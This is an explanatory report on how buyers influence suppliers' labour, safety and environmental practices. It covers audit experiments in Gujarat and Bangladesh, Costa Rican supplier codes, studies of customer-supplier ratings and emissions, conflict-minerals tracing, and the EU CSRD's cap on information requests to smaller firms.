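The experiment ran for two years and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose half of the plants for a new system, in which they assigned each plant an auditor who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

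Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely put a plant's pollution below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that better incentives improved the reports without a need for more honest auditors.

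The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants typically differ), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, and it kept the harshest penalties for the worst polluters, which gave them good reason to reduce their pollution.

Duflo and colleagues changed four things at once in their Gujarat experiment, so it can't isolate the effect of no longer letting plants choose and pay their auditors. In the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied, who paid for the audit was, on its own, associated with a difference of only 8% in recorded violations. The settings are too different to compare directly, but a brand that only takes over paying for audits probably shouldn't expect results like those in Gujarat.

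Brands could also copy the other measures by assigning the auditors and sending a second team unannounced to repeat some of the checks. This would work well for fire exits but less well for overtime. Inspectors can measure smoke again two weeks later, but to check overtime the second team would have to rely on the same time sheets as the first, and managers may have falsified them.

### The Bangladesh Accord

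Many large buyers were already monitoring their Bangladeshi suppliers under their own codes when Rana Plaza collapsed. Afterwards, European buyers signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with labour unions.

Under an ordinary code, the brand writes the rules, judges whether the factory has met them and decides what happens if it hasn't. The brand makes no promises that workers could enforce. The Accord also placed duties on the brands. They had to pay for a shared inspection programme, require their suppliers to make repairs and ensure that the suppliers could afford them. Unions could take a brand that failed to do so to binding arbitration. In 2018, one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle a case brought by unions, which accused it of letting repairs at its suppliers run late.

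The inspectors worked for the Accord and published their reports, so a brand could not quietly ignore a bad result. A factory that refused to make repairs risked losing all the signatories' orders at once. But the Accord covered only fire, electrical and structural safety, and pay and working hours were left to each brand's own code.

Boudreau writes that several American retailers refused to sign the Accord because of the unions' role and the arbitration clause. They instead formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had 29 members and between 600 and 700 supplier factories. The Alliance also enforced its rules jointly, so a factory that it suspended lost the business of every member. It suspended 179 factories in five and a half years. The Alliance therefore had much the same power over factories as the Accord, but it gave unions no comparable power over its members.

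### Safety committees in Bangladesh

Boudreau used the Alliance's work to test the effect of close enforcement. In July 2013, Bangladesh changed its labour law to require a safety committee, with equal numbers of workers and managers, in every factory with at least 50 workers. The committee must meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter. Factory owners saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining and resisted. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules, and then did little to enforce them.

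The experiment began in 2017 with 84 factories employing nearly 92,000 people. Boudreau randomly chose 41 to enter the Alliance's enforcement programme at once, and the other 43 had to wait. At the start, all but one of the factories that stayed in the study had a committee on paper. In a tenth of them the committee had never met, and in another 16% it had met only once. Some of the committees were new, but symbolic implementation also looks like this in its early months.

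Four members of each committee attended two days of training. The committee then wrote a six-month plan with dates for its meetings, risk assessments and other duties. The factory had to send proof of each one within two or three days. Alliance staff followed up with phone calls and visits, some unannounced. A factory that repeatedly failed to send proof moved closer to suspension.

After about five months, committees in the programme met more often and carried out more risk assessments. Compliance with the law was 0.22 standard deviations higher than in the waiting group. An index of safety conditions and awareness rose by 0.16 standard deviations, mostly because the factories did better on an independent assessor's checklist.

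In the 62 factories with usable records, clinic visits as a share of the workforce fell by 15–16%. The official injury registers showed a slight increase, almost all of it in minor injuries. Both can be true, because a functioning committee may prevent accidents while also encouraging workers to report those that do happen. Boudreau had expected this and planned to rely mainly on the safety index. A buyer looking only at the injury registers might have concluded that the programme had made the factories more dangerous.

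Factories showed no sign of cutting wages or jobs to pay for the committees. Output per hour did not clearly change, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than about 3%.

The gains came mainly from factories that were already well managed. Poorly managed factories did not improve, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction. This is consistent with the Nike evidence. The threat of suspension gives managers a reason to comply, but not the skills to run a meeting or follow up a complaint. In poorly managed factories, tighter enforcement without practical help may cause annoyance and achieve little else.

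Four to five months later, after the intensive monitoring had ended, the committees still complied better than those in the waiting group. The factories' safety advantage had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. The overall effect on job satisfaction had become positive because of gains at the better-managed factories.

All the factories in the experiment were under the Alliance's ordinary monitoring, so the results measure what close enforcement adds to that. None had a fatal accident during the study, and the experiment can't show whether the committees would prevent another Rana Plaza. The factories were also large, with almost 1,200 employees on average in the waiting group. A workshop with 50 employees may not have a manager with time to document every meeting.

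### Who gained and who lost in Costa Rica

Better working conditions usually cost money, and in *Responsible Sourcing?*, Alfaro-Ureña, Faber and colleagues (2022) studied who pays for them in Costa Rica. They searched company reports, press releases and news coverage, and found 165 occasions between 2009 and 2019 when multinationals introduced new requirements on working conditions for their suppliers. They linked these to official records of sales between firms and of workers' pay. The study covers the whole economy, including the local service firms that make most of the sales to multinationals. By 2019, firms that sold to a multinational with such requirements accounted for 38% of Costa Rican firms' output.

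The researchers compared firms that already supplied a multinational in the year before its code took effect with firms that supplied other multinationals. If the two groups were on similar paths beforehand, a gap that opens afterwards is probably due to the code. The comparison could mislead, though, if a multinational introduced its code when its Costa Rican suppliers were already in difficulty. The researchers therefore also ran the analysis using only codes that a global headquarters had imposed on suppliers worldwide, without special regard to Costa Rica.

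Four years after a multinational introduced a code, exposed suppliers' sales were about 7% lower and their employment about 6% lower than they would otherwise have been, according to the researchers' summary on the economics site VoxEU. Smaller suppliers in less regulated service industries bore most of the loss. Suppliers sold less both to the multinational and to other customers, and some stopped supplying the multinational altogether. The supplier's-choice model predicts this exit when a contract's margin is too small to cover the cost of compliance.

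Monthly pay at suppliers exposed to the codes rose by 1.5% on average, and by 4.3% for workers who had started in the lowest-paid quarter. But the number of workers in that quarter fell by about 8% relative to the number in the best-paid quarter. The codes raised pay for the low-paid workers who kept their jobs, but made suppliers less willing to employ low-paid workers.

These comparisons leave out everyone who worked elsewhere, so the researchers built a model of the whole economy. In the model, the codes raise the cost of employing low-wage workers at exposed suppliers by about 12%. This is more than the rise in pay, probably partly because codes also require things like benefits, paid leave and safer workplaces. Suppliers then hire fewer people, which weakens demand for low-wage workers across the economy. They also sell some of their output at home, where prices rise.

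About a third of Costa Rica's low-wage workers had jobs at exposed suppliers before the codes. In the model, their real incomes rise by about 8%, while those of the other two thirds fall by about 3%. If everyone started with the same income, the average gain would be about 0.7% (a third of 8% minus two thirds of 3%).

The losses to other workers are less certain than the changes at the suppliers, because they come from the model. An earlier draft of the paper, from March 2022, gave a gain of about 5% and a loss of about 2%. The later version also found a gain and a loss, but their sizes depend on how the researchers set up the model. Official records also miss much informal work, and Costa Rica is richer than many countries where brands buy their clothes. Still, a brand that surveyed only its own suppliers' workers would see their gains but miss the losses to workers elsewhere.

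### Prices and deadlines

Critics of supplier codes argue that buyers undermine their own rules. A brand's compliance department asks a factory to pay for overtime and limit the working week, while its purchasing department, which decides who gets the order, asks for a lower price and faster delivery.

A deadline can make a code impossible to follow. Suppose a factory works six ten-hour days a week, the most the brand's code allows, and needs the full two weeks before the shipping date to finish an order. The brand then approves the fabric colour two days late but keeps the shipping date. To ship on time, the factory would have to fit 120 hours of work into ten days, which means 12-hour days and a 72-hour week. It can break the code, ship late at its own expense, or send some of the work to a workshop that no auditor has visited.

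In an invented example, a factory sells a shirt for $5, of which 60 cents pays for low-wage labour and 15 cents is profit. If the code raises that labour cost by 12%, as in the Costa Rican model, it adds 7.2 cents per shirt. A factory bearing this alone would lose almost half its profit. If the buyer covered 80% of it through a higher price, the factory would lose less than a tenth. But if the buyer's purchasing department also negotiated the price down by 3%, the factory would lose another 15 cents, about twice the full cost of the code.

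Buyers can reply that many factories break the rules because they are badly run, and some evidence supports this. At Nike's suppliers, wage and hour violations fell with the adoption of lean manufacturing, and in Bangladesh the Alliance's enforcement worked where management was already good. Buyers can also point to Costa Rica, where, by one estimate, suppliers passed on about 80% of their extra labour costs to the multinationals. If that is right, the multinationals paid for most of the improvement they asked for.

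The estimate comes from one country and covers costs but not deadlines. The remaining 20% also matters to a supplier with thin margins. Alfaro Ureña, Faber and colleagues warn in *The promise and pitfalls of responsible sourcing in global value chains* (2024) that workers gain less, and may even lose, when suppliers have so little bargaining power that they bear the cost themselves. A small factory with one dominant customer is in this position. Better management helps such a factory only up to a point, because good scheduling cannot make up for a customer that keeps changing the order.

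A brand that wants to pay more to raise wages at a supplier factory may buy only a tenth of the factory's output. The factory can't easily pay its workers more just on the days when they sew that brand's shirts, so if the brand alone pays a higher price, it also raises wages on its competitors' orders.

This is an argument for buyers to act together, as they did under the Accord, which included help for suppliers to pay for repairs. Some brands have since tried to act together on wages too. The members of ACT, an initiative between clothing brands and the global union federation IndustriALL, have agreed to list wages separately in the prices they negotiate, so that a buyer pushing for a lower price can see whether the money would come out of workers' pay.

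## Do suppliers follow their customers' sustainability practices?

Factory audits show what suppliers do when a brand is checking on them. Researchers have also looked for a broader influence by comparing the sustainability records of thousands of customers and suppliers. Companies with good records tend to have suppliers with good records. The customers may have led their suppliers to improve, or they may have chosen suppliers that already had good records.

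Suppose a retailer has ten suppliers. Eight score 65 out of 100 for sustainability and two score 40, so the average is 60. If the retailer replaces the two weakest with firms that score 80, the average rises to 68, even though no supplier has changed its practices.

### Ratings of customers and their suppliers

Dai, Liang and Ng (2019), in *Socially Responsible Corporate Customers*, followed individual pairs of firms over time. They combined a database of who sells to whom with sustainability ratings from Thomson Reuters, which gave them 34,117 customer-supplier pairs in 50 countries between 2003 and 2015. The ratings run from 0 to 100 and compare a company's environmental and social record with those of others in its industry. (The 2021 journal version of the paper reaches the same main conclusions.)

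When a customer had a higher rating in one year, its supplier tended to have a higher rating the next, but a supplier's rating did not predict its customer's later rating. The customer's rating also did not predict the ratings of similar firms that did not supply it, which makes it less likely that whole industries were simply improving together.

A typical difference between customers' scores (one standard deviation, or about 27 points) has a small effect on any one supplier, raising its score by about one point. Dai and colleagues report an increase of about 8%, but that is the total across all of a customer's suppliers, of which there are 4.6 on average.

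Suppliers can still influence their customers through the products they sell. *Climate Innovation and Carbon Emissions*, a study of American firms, finds that customers' direct emissions fall when their suppliers patent more climate-friendly products. A customer may pollute less because it bought a more efficient machine, even if it ignores its supplier's environmental policy.

### Close votes and product scandals

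Customers' and suppliers' ratings could be linked even if customers have no influence, because responsible customers may choose suppliers whose managers already plan to improve. To address this, Dai and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, as in the study of Gap's suppliers. They compared suppliers of firms whose shareholders had narrowly passed a proposal on social or environmental matters with suppliers of firms whose shareholders had narrowly rejected one.

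After a narrow pass, suppliers scored about 7 points higher the following year. This result is significant only at the lenient 10% level, and it is strangely large. In the main analysis, a supplier's score rose by 0.04 points for each extra point on the customer's score, so a 7-point rise would require the customer's score to rise by 175 points on a 100-point scale. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. Random errors in the ratings would also make the 0.04 estimate too small, and chance may have made the 7-point estimate too big, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

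Dai and colleagues also looked at two product scandals. In 2008, infant formula containing the industrial chemical melamine made an estimated 300,000 babies in China ill. In 2013, Toyota and other carmakers recalled millions of cars, many because of dangerous airbags made by the supplier Takata. In those years, food and car companies with high ratings for product responsibility had suppliers with higher product ratings the year after. A typical difference in customers' ratings was associated with a supplier rating about 9% to 11% higher. In other years, the estimated associations in the same industries were slightly negative.

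Customers may therefore pay attention to their suppliers' products mainly when a scandal frightens them. But the scandals also frightened regulators and consumers, and suppliers with responsible customers may have been better able to respond to those groups too.

### Customers also choose

Customers can influence their suppliers' practices and also choose suppliers that already have good ones. *Do Corporate Customers Prefer Socially Responsible Suppliers?* (Tao, Wu and Zhao, 2022) compares the new suppliers that American companies chose with rivals they could have chosen. Firms with better sustainability records were more likely to get the business, especially in competitive industries and when the customer also had a good record. Dai and colleagues also found signs of selection in new relationships, but the customer's influence remained after they excluded observations from the start of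 each relationship.

*Climate Policies in Supply Chains* (Homroy and Rauf, 2023) found no evidence that companies with emission targets were more likely to pick new suppliers that already had climate policies. Replacing a supplier is expensive, so a buyer may prefer to ask its current one to adopt a climate policy.

Selection can also put pressure on a supplier, because a firm that expects customers to look at its rating has a reason to improve it. *The role of corporate social responsibility (CSR) information in supply-chain contracting* (Darendeli, Fiechter and colleagues, 2022) studies what happened when such ratings became available for more firms. Thomson Reuters already rated the companies in the Russell 1000, an index of the largest listed American firms, and in 2017 it began to rate those in the Russell 2000, an index of smaller ones. Customers could now compare these smaller suppliers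 easily, although the suppliers' own practices had not suddenly changed.

Suppliers with low ratings then signed about 32% fewer new contracts and gained about 31% fewer new customers than they otherwise would have. Suppliers with high ratings gained nothing. Darendeli and colleagues consider these figures upper bounds, because most of the lost contracts had little economic importance. They couldn't see which side had turned the contracts down, but the losses were larger where the supplier was easy to replace, which suggests that the customers did.

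A supplier can therefore lose business because of a poor public rating even if no customer has inspected it. It can respond by changing its conduct, or it can only try to raise its rating. Darendeli and colleagues found that the low-rated suppliers gradually launched more sustainability initiatives, but found only weak evidence that they broke fewer laws.

### New rules in the customer's country

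Christoph Schiller, a finance researcher at Arizona State University, used changes in the law to separate customers' influence on suppliers from their tendency to choose suppliers with similar practices. In 2012, for example, France required listed companies to report on more than 40 environmental and social indicators. A Brazilian supplier to a French company is not directly subject to this law. Schiller compared such suppliers with others in the same country that had no customers under the new rules.

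In a summary of his paper *Global Supply-Chain Networks and Corporate Social Responsibility*, Schiller reports that suppliers' scores rose by 3% to 4% more than those of a comparison group after their foreign customers became subject to new rules. The full sample covers 70,000 customer-supplier relationships in 52 countries. This is good evidence that requirements spread from customers to suppliers. But these customers were responding to national rules, and a company that sets its own standard voluntarily may push its suppliers less.

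Schiller disagrees with Dai and colleagues about where customers influence suppliers. Schiller found the strongest effects when the customer's country had higher standards than the supplier's. Dai and colleagues found no significant effect there and suggest that the changes were too expensive for those suppliers. Both studies used largely the same databases and years, so the disagreement probably comes from their methods. Schiller looked at changes after a new rule, while Dai and colleagues mainly compared ratings across pairs of firms. This gap in the evidence matters because Western brands that buy from factories in poorer countries are customers of this kind.

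### From ratings to pollution and misconduct

Environmental ratings depend partly on a company's policies and commitments and on how much it discloses. A supplier might therefore improve its rating by writing down what it already does, and a rating can miss bad conduct for the same reason.

Schiller checked his results against the toxic emissions that American facilities must report to the government. After new environmental requirements took effect in their foreign customers' countries, US suppliers' toxic emissions fell by 27% compared with those of other suppliers, he says in an interview in Schiller and Wei (2023), *Corporate Social Responsibility and Global Value Chains facing Increased Risks*. The cuts were particularly large for chemicals dangerous to people, such as those that cause cancer. Suppliers also faced fewer penalties and lawsuits after their customers adopted sustainability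 policies. Suppliers could not get these results just by improving their policy documents, although the facilities do report their own emissions.

Big customers may also discourage lawbreaking more generally. *Do Major Corporate Customers Deter Supplier Misconduct?* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2021) found that firms that depended on a few large customers were less likely to commit misconduct and faced lower penalties. Misconduct also fell significantly after a firm gained a major customer. This makes it less likely that major customers had just picked firms with clean records, although a firm that is already improving its conduct may find it easier to win a big contract.

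Chen and colleagues also found signs that major customers leave after severe violations. This fits the supplier's-choice model, because losing a major customer costs a supplier a large margin. A supplier with hundreds of small customers would lose much less if one of them left.

### Whether suppliers cut their carbon emissions

Companies divide their greenhouse gas emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers what they emit directly, Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy they buy, and Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of their value chain, including their suppliers. A company that promises to cut its Scope 3 emissions needs its suppliers to emit less, but there is conflicting evidence from studies on whether those suppliers do.

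Homroy and Rauf found that many suppliers changed only their policies. They studied 793 firms, mostly North American, from 2010 to 2020. After a customer adopted an emission target, its suppliers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to have their own target in the first year and 13.4 points more likely by the fourth. Suppliers also became more likely to link managers' pay to climate goals. But their emissions did not fall significantly, and they did not spend significantly more on equipment or research that might have reduced emissions later.

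The exceptions were suppliers with high profit margins and those close to their customers. Both groups increased their investment after adopting a target, but their emissions had not yet fallen. Homroy and Rauf think that suppliers with thin margins can't afford the changes and that distant customers can't easily check on their suppliers. They give the example of PepsiCo, which guaranteed its potato suppliers in India above-market prices and gave them technical advice. The farmers used less water and less harmful fertiliser.

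*Symbolic Compliance Along the Supply Chain* (Mao and Li, 2026) found that, among listed companies in China, suppliers whose customers put more climate pressure on them disclosed more about emissions in their value chains. It found no evidence that these suppliers emitted less or invested more in environmental protection.

Other studies did find cuts in emissions. *Corporate Disclosures for Green Supply Chains* (2024) reports that suppliers reduced their emissions after their customers began to disclose Scope 3 figures. Deng (2025), in *The Effect of Customer Demand for Carbon Disclosures along Supply Chains*, found that suppliers' direct emissions fell after their customers joined a programme that asks suppliers for climate data. The cuts were larger when the customers had more bargaining power.

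*Deep and Shallow Decarbonization in Supply Chains* (Beck and Pedraza, 2026) helps explain the disagreement. Beck and Pedraza studied customers whose climate targets were approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks whether companies' targets are in line with climate science. They compared about 11,000 of these customers' suppliers with about 13,000 suppliers that never had such a customer. After the initiative approved a customer's target, suppliers' emissions per dollar of revenue fell by 8.8% on average.

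The cuts behind this average came from suppliers that had started with above-median emissions per dollar, which they reduced by about 19%. The cleaner half made no further cuts but bought many more carbon offsets, which are credits for emission reductions elsewhere. On average, suppliers with climate-committed customers also bought credits from lower-rated projects. Beck and Pedraza suggest that the cleaner firms had already made the cheap improvements and that customers were watching the dirtiest suppliers more closely.

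Emissions per dollar can also fall without any change in a factory. If a supplier emits 1,000 tonnes on $10 million of revenue and its revenue rises to $11 million, its emissions per dollar fall by 9% even if its emissions stay the same. Across all the suppliers, total emissions dipped in the year of approval but returned to their earlier level within two years. The dirtier half of the suppliers cut their total emissions by about 15%, but they had polluted slightly more than their comparison group in the two years before the approval, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal.

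Beck and Pedraza found no such improvement when a customer had only announced that it would set a target. This finding fits the results of Homroy and Rauf, who counted companies' self-reported targets whether or not anyone had checked them. But it doesn't explain why suppliers in the 2024 study cut emissions after their customers began to disclose. A customer that has to publish a figure for its suppliers' emissions may start asking about them, but this is a guess. The evidence that suppliers really cut emissions is strongest for heavily polluting suppliers whose customers have made a commitment that a third party has checked.

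### Who gains financially

Dai and colleagues found that when a customer and its supplier both had good sustainability ratings, each had lower administrative costs relative to its size and a higher market valuation, but only the customer's sales grew faster. Schiller found that American suppliers became more profitable and more valuable after their foreign customers became subject to new rules, perhaps because the suppliers' better records attracted other buyers.

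Investors don't always expect suppliers to benefit from a customer's sustainability mandate. *The New Regulator in Town* (2018) examined how suppliers' share prices responded when a dominant retailer imposed one. Suppliers' short-term returns fell on average, though the effect depended on how much power the retailer and supplier each had. The study quotes a supplier from earlier research who recalled a retailer's message as "You WILL provide us with a sustainable product."

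These results come mostly from listed companies, because those are the firms with ratings and share prices. The Costa Rican study of labour codes, which also covered small firms, found losses instead, mostly among smaller suppliers. Some of the difference may arise because labour codes raise wages directly. But a listed company can also spread the cost of a sustainability manager over far more orders than a workshop with twelve employees can.

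There is little data on such workshops. Lundquist (2026) notes in *Multinational corporation supplier transparency* that official statistics generally don't show the size of the firms in multinationals' supply chains, and that private data providers often charge for this information. Small suppliers have less bargaining power, so they may give in to customers more easily. If Homroy and Rauf are right about thin margins, small suppliers may also be more likely to respond only by adopting a policy.

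### Who answers a climate questionnaire

Many customers ask for climate data through CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that runs a shared questionnaire. In 2008, 19 buyers used it to ask 2,318 suppliers about their climate impact, and 634 (27%) answered. By 2019, 125 buyers were sending more than 13,000 requests and almost 7,000 companies answered, according to CDP's *The power of supply chains to change the world* (2019). In a later round described in Energy Monitor's *Taking ownership of supply chain emissions*, about 200 buyers asked nearly 27,000 suppliers about climate, forests and water. About 42% responded, and only 44% of those had climate targets.

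Suppliers often have no legal duty to respond to their customers' sustainability practices. According to IESE Insight, a publication of the Spanish business school IESE, some find it too costly, and others don't consider the customer important enough to justify the effort.

Jira and Toffel (2013), in *Engaging Supply Chains in Climate Change*, used data from CDP's programme in 49 countries to study which suppliers shared climate information with their buyers. Suppliers were more likely to share it when many buyers asked and when those buyers seemed committed to using it. Suppliers in more profitable industries and in countries that regulated greenhouse gases were also more likely to share it. The same factors influenced how complete the information was and whether suppliers made it public.

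Suppliers are more likely to reply when they receive many requests. This fits the supplier's-choice model, in which a shared standard strengthens the incentive to comply. The buyer's commitment also matters, which suggests that suppliers notice when nobody reads their answers. A buyer could probably get more replies by telling suppliers how it will use the data when choosing whom to buy from.

The suppliers that answer are unlikely to be typical. If those with the worst records or the thinnest margins don't answer, a buyer's average will make its supply chain look better than it is. The average may also rise from one year to the next because different suppliers answered.

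### Whether first-tier suppliers pass requirements on

A supplier that improves its practices may not ask its own suppliers to do the same. More than 56% of the companies that disclose to CDP have initiatives to reduce their emissions, but only 15% aim them at their value chains, according to a 2024 report by CDP and the bank HSBC.

Marshall, McCarthy and colleagues (2016), in *Piggy in the Middle*, surveyed managers at 156 firms to find out when first-tier suppliers pass on socially responsible practices, such as monitoring their own suppliers' working conditions and developing products that benefit workers. Suppliers were more likely to pass these practices on if they respected the customer's expertise or wanted to follow its example. Threats, formal authority and rewards had no significant effect.

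This seems to conflict with the studies in which powerful customers had more influence, but those studies mostly looked at what suppliers did themselves. It is much harder for a customer to see whether a supplier monitors other firms, so a threat to punish a supplier that doesn't is less believable. Managers may also prefer to say they admired a customer rather than feared it, and a survey of 156 firms could miss a modest effect.

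A customer can also get others to ask suppliers to adopt sustainability practices. An article in BusinessDay describes multinationals that help their first-tier suppliers become full members of industry associations, whose standards require those suppliers to assess their own suppliers.

### Tracing minerals back to the smelter

The United States has required many companies to seek information from far beyond their direct suppliers. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led to rules on tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, because armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo were profiting from the trade in these minerals. Companies that report to the US securities regulator and need these minerals for their products must try to find out whether the minerals came from Congo or a neighbouring country.

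A phone maker usually buys tantalum as part of a component, from a firm that may be several steps removed from the smelter. Many of the firms in between have no reporting duty of their own, but the phone maker still has to get answers from them.

Electronics companies developed a shared spreadsheet for this purpose, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template. A supplier states which of the four metals its products contain, whether any came from the region, how many of its own suppliers have replied and which smelters processed the metal. To get the answers, it sends the same spreadsheet to its suppliers, who send it to theirs. Suppliers can stop passing the spreadsheet on once it reaches the smelters, because there are far fewer smelters than component makers and an industry programme audits where the smelters get their ore. After smelting, it is very hard to tell which mine a metal came from.

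Companies filed their first reports in 2014. The Government Accountability Office, which does audits and investigations for Congress, estimated that 30% of them could determine after their initial inquiries whether their minerals came from the region. The share rose to 49% in 2015, and the first year's experience and a common form seem to have helped a lot. By 2018 the share had reached only 56%. A company with hundreds of suppliers may need answers from nearly all of them before it can rule out the region.

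Even these figures overstate how well companies could trace their minerals. A company could say that its minerals came from elsewhere without knowing which mine they came from, and it often had to rely on its suppliers' word. Many suppliers also fill in one spreadsheet for their whole business, listing every smelter they use for any customer, so a phone maker doesn't know which of those smelters produced the metal in its phones.

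## The EU sustainability reporting law and its limit on requests to smaller firms

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), introduced in January 2023, covers nearly every subject found in a sustainability report, from greenhouse gases and water to pay, child labour and bribery, whereas the American rules on conflict minerals cover four metals. Companies subject to the directive must report how they affect people and the environment, and how environmental and social problems affect their business. Their reports must cover their value chain as well as their own operations, so the law also affects many firms that have no duty to report.

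### How the law produced questionnaires

A company that has to report carbon emissions can look up its own fuel and electricity bills, but it has to ask its suppliers about theirs. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), the detailed rules under the CSRD, set out which figures the company needs. An outside auditor checks the report, so the company has another reason to get its suppliers' figures in writing. According to the law firm Linklaters, large companies in practice asked every supplier, however small, to fill in detailed questionnaires.

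The original CSRD limited these requests only indirectly. The ESRS could not require companies to collect more information from small and medium-sized suppliers than listed small firms would have to report themselves. This restricted the people who wrote the standards but did not stop a cautious company from asking its suppliers for more. Paul Gisby of Accountancy Europe, which represents accountants, says in *Sustainability reporting* (2026), an article from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, that the original law did very little to protect small firms from requests "from all sides".

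It is hard to say how heavy the burden was. The preamble to *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which reformed the CSRD, cites evidence that firms in the value chain receive disproportionate requests. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive 2013/34/EU* (2026) is milder, stating that requests are "sometimes" disproportionate and come in differing, uncoordinated and overlapping questionnaires. Neither text gives figures for how many firms received requests, how much the questionnaires overlapped or what it cost to answer them.

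The spread of CDP's climate questionnaire gives some idea of the volume of requests, but its recipients include large companies, and buyers were sending it long before the CSRD existed. Some of the paperwork that small firms blame on the law would probably have reached them anyway.

### Who must still report

The 2026 reform is known as the Omnibus I Directive because it amends several laws at once. The CSRD originally applied to all large companies and to listed small and medium-sized ones, except the very smallest. Under the reform, a company has to report only if its net turnover is above €450 million and it has more than 1,000 employees on average. A parent company applies the same two tests to its group as a whole.

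The new thresholds apply to financial years that start in 2027 or later. Some companies below the new thresholds had already begun to report under the old rules, and national governments may exempt these companies from reporting for 2025 and 2026.

The reform also limits what the remaining reporting companies may demand from firms in their value chains. The European Parliament and Council protected firms with no more than 1,000 employees, regardless of turnover, although the ICAEW article gives a turnover limit of €450 million. Because the test for reporting has two parts and the test for protection has only one, some companies neither have to report nor qualify for protection.

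| Employees | Net turnover | Must report | Protected by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | €10 million | No | Yes |
| 900 | €600 million | No | Yes |
| 1,500 | €300 million | No | No |
| 1,500 | €600 million | Yes | No |

The company in the third row might be a cleaning contractor or a clothing manufacturer, both of which need many workers for each euro of sales. It doesn't have to publish a sustainability report, but its customers can still require it to answer questionnaires of any length.

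A supplier can declare its size in writing. The customer does not have to check the declaration, but it can't rely on one that it knows, or should know, is plainly wrong. The definition of a protected firm doesn't mention where the firm is based, so a small American firm like Turn could count as protected if its customers report under the CSRD.

Linklaters notes that it is uncertain whether the cap applies to large groups from outside the EU, which report under a separate part of the law if they do enough business in the EU. The directive defines a reporting company by reference to the main reporting duty, which suggests that the cap does not apply to these groups. If so, a small German supplier could have more protection against requests from a German customer than from an American one.

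### The voluntary standard and the cap

To limit requests, the legislators needed a list of what a small firm can reasonably provide, and they took it from an existing voluntary reporting standard for small and medium-sized firms. EFRAG, which advises the Commission on reporting standards, had finished the standard in December 2024 after four months of consultation and field tests. The Commission recommended it in July 2025 and adopted a slightly revised version on 3 July 2026.

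A firm that uses the standard can answer only a basic set of questions or also answer a comprehensive set, which banks and corporate customers are more likely to want. EFRAG's *2026 Voluntary Standard* (2026) reproduces the final text, including an annex that lists what the cap covers. The list has 23 entries for firms with 11 to 1,000 employees and nine for firms with 10 or fewer.

| Subject | Firms of every size up to 1,000 | Also for firms with more than 10 employees |
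|---|---|---|
| The business | Parts of the standard used, whether subsidiaries are included, basic facts such as turnover and sites | Main products, markets and business relationships |
| Environment | Nothing | Energy use, Scope 1 and 2 emissions, water withdrawn, circular-economy principles, waste, share of waste recycled |
| Workforce | Staff by contract and by gender, accidents, minimum wage, collective bargaining, training hours | Staff turnover |
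| Human rights | Nothing | Code of conduct or policy, complaints procedure, confirmed incidents among staff and among others such as workers in the value chain |

A customer therefore can't require a ten-person firm to provide any environmental figures for the customer's CSRD report. The Commission added this lighter treatment after respondents to its consultations doubted whether the smallest firms could manage the standard. A workshop with twelve employees is just over the size limit, so the full list applies to it.

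The cap covers fewer items than the standard. The Commission included only the items that every firm using the standard has to report, and left out those that are voluntary or apply only in certain circumstances. Its draft labelled every item by category. According to Haufe's *EU veröffentlicht finalen VS*, a news report from a German specialist publisher, the final version drops the labels but keeps the list for the cap unchanged.

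The voluntary standard has two conflicting purposes. A small firm may want a detailed standard because a fuller report could help it get a loan. But the standard also limits what the firm's customers may require, so a shorter standard protects the firm better. The European Commission gave this as a reason for making few changes, since any significant addition would have raised the limit. The separate list for the limit eases the conflict, because the Commission can now add an optional question to the standard without letting customers insist on an answer.

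### When the cap starts to apply

The EU published the standard in its Official Journal on 21 September 2026, and it came into force three days later, according to *Voluntary sustainability standard and value chain cap enter EU law* by XBRL, a consortium for digital business reporting. Small firms have been able to use the standard since then, but the cap applies only to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027. For a company whose financial year starts in July, the cap applies from July 2027.

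The voluntary standard is an EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The right to refuse extra questions comes from the Omnibus I Directive, which governments have to write into national law before a supplier can rely on it against a customer. They have until 19 March 2027, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. In a country that waits until the deadline, a supplier that receives a long questionnaire in January 2027 may know the limit but not yet be able to enforce it.

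### A 60-person supplier and two questions

Suppose that a company subject to the CSRD buys brackets from a metalworking firm with 60 employees. For its 2027 sustainability report, it asks the firm for two figures:

- its Scope 1 and 2 emissions, from its own fuel and the energy it buys
- its Scope 3 emissions, from the rest of its value chain

The first figure is inside the cap. The customer may require it in the contract, and the supplier then has to provide it. Without such a clause, the supplier has no duty to answer, because the directive does not oblige any firm in the value chain to provide sustainability information. The customer should ask only for information it needs, even if the cap allows more.

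The second figure is outside the cap, so the customer may ask for it but may not require it. The customer must also tell the supplier that the question goes beyond the EU voluntary standard and that the supplier has a statutory right to decline to answer it. A note beside the question could do this.

If the contract already requires both figures for the customer's CSRD report, the part about Scope 3 isn't binding, but the rest of the contract remains valid. The customer must also give notice when it requests information indirectly, for example through a flow-down clause. If the bracket maker has to pass the questionnaire on to a 20-person plating workshop, the customer must make sure the workshop learns of its right to decline.

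One of the two figures is much harder to produce than the other. For example, the supplier might burn 10,000 litres of diesel a year, which emits 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per litre, and use 300 megawatt-hours of electricity from a grid that emits 0.2 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Its emissions would be 27 tonnes for Scope 1 and 60 tonnes for Scope 2, or 87 tonnes in total. Someone in the office could work this out from the fuel receipts and electricity bills.

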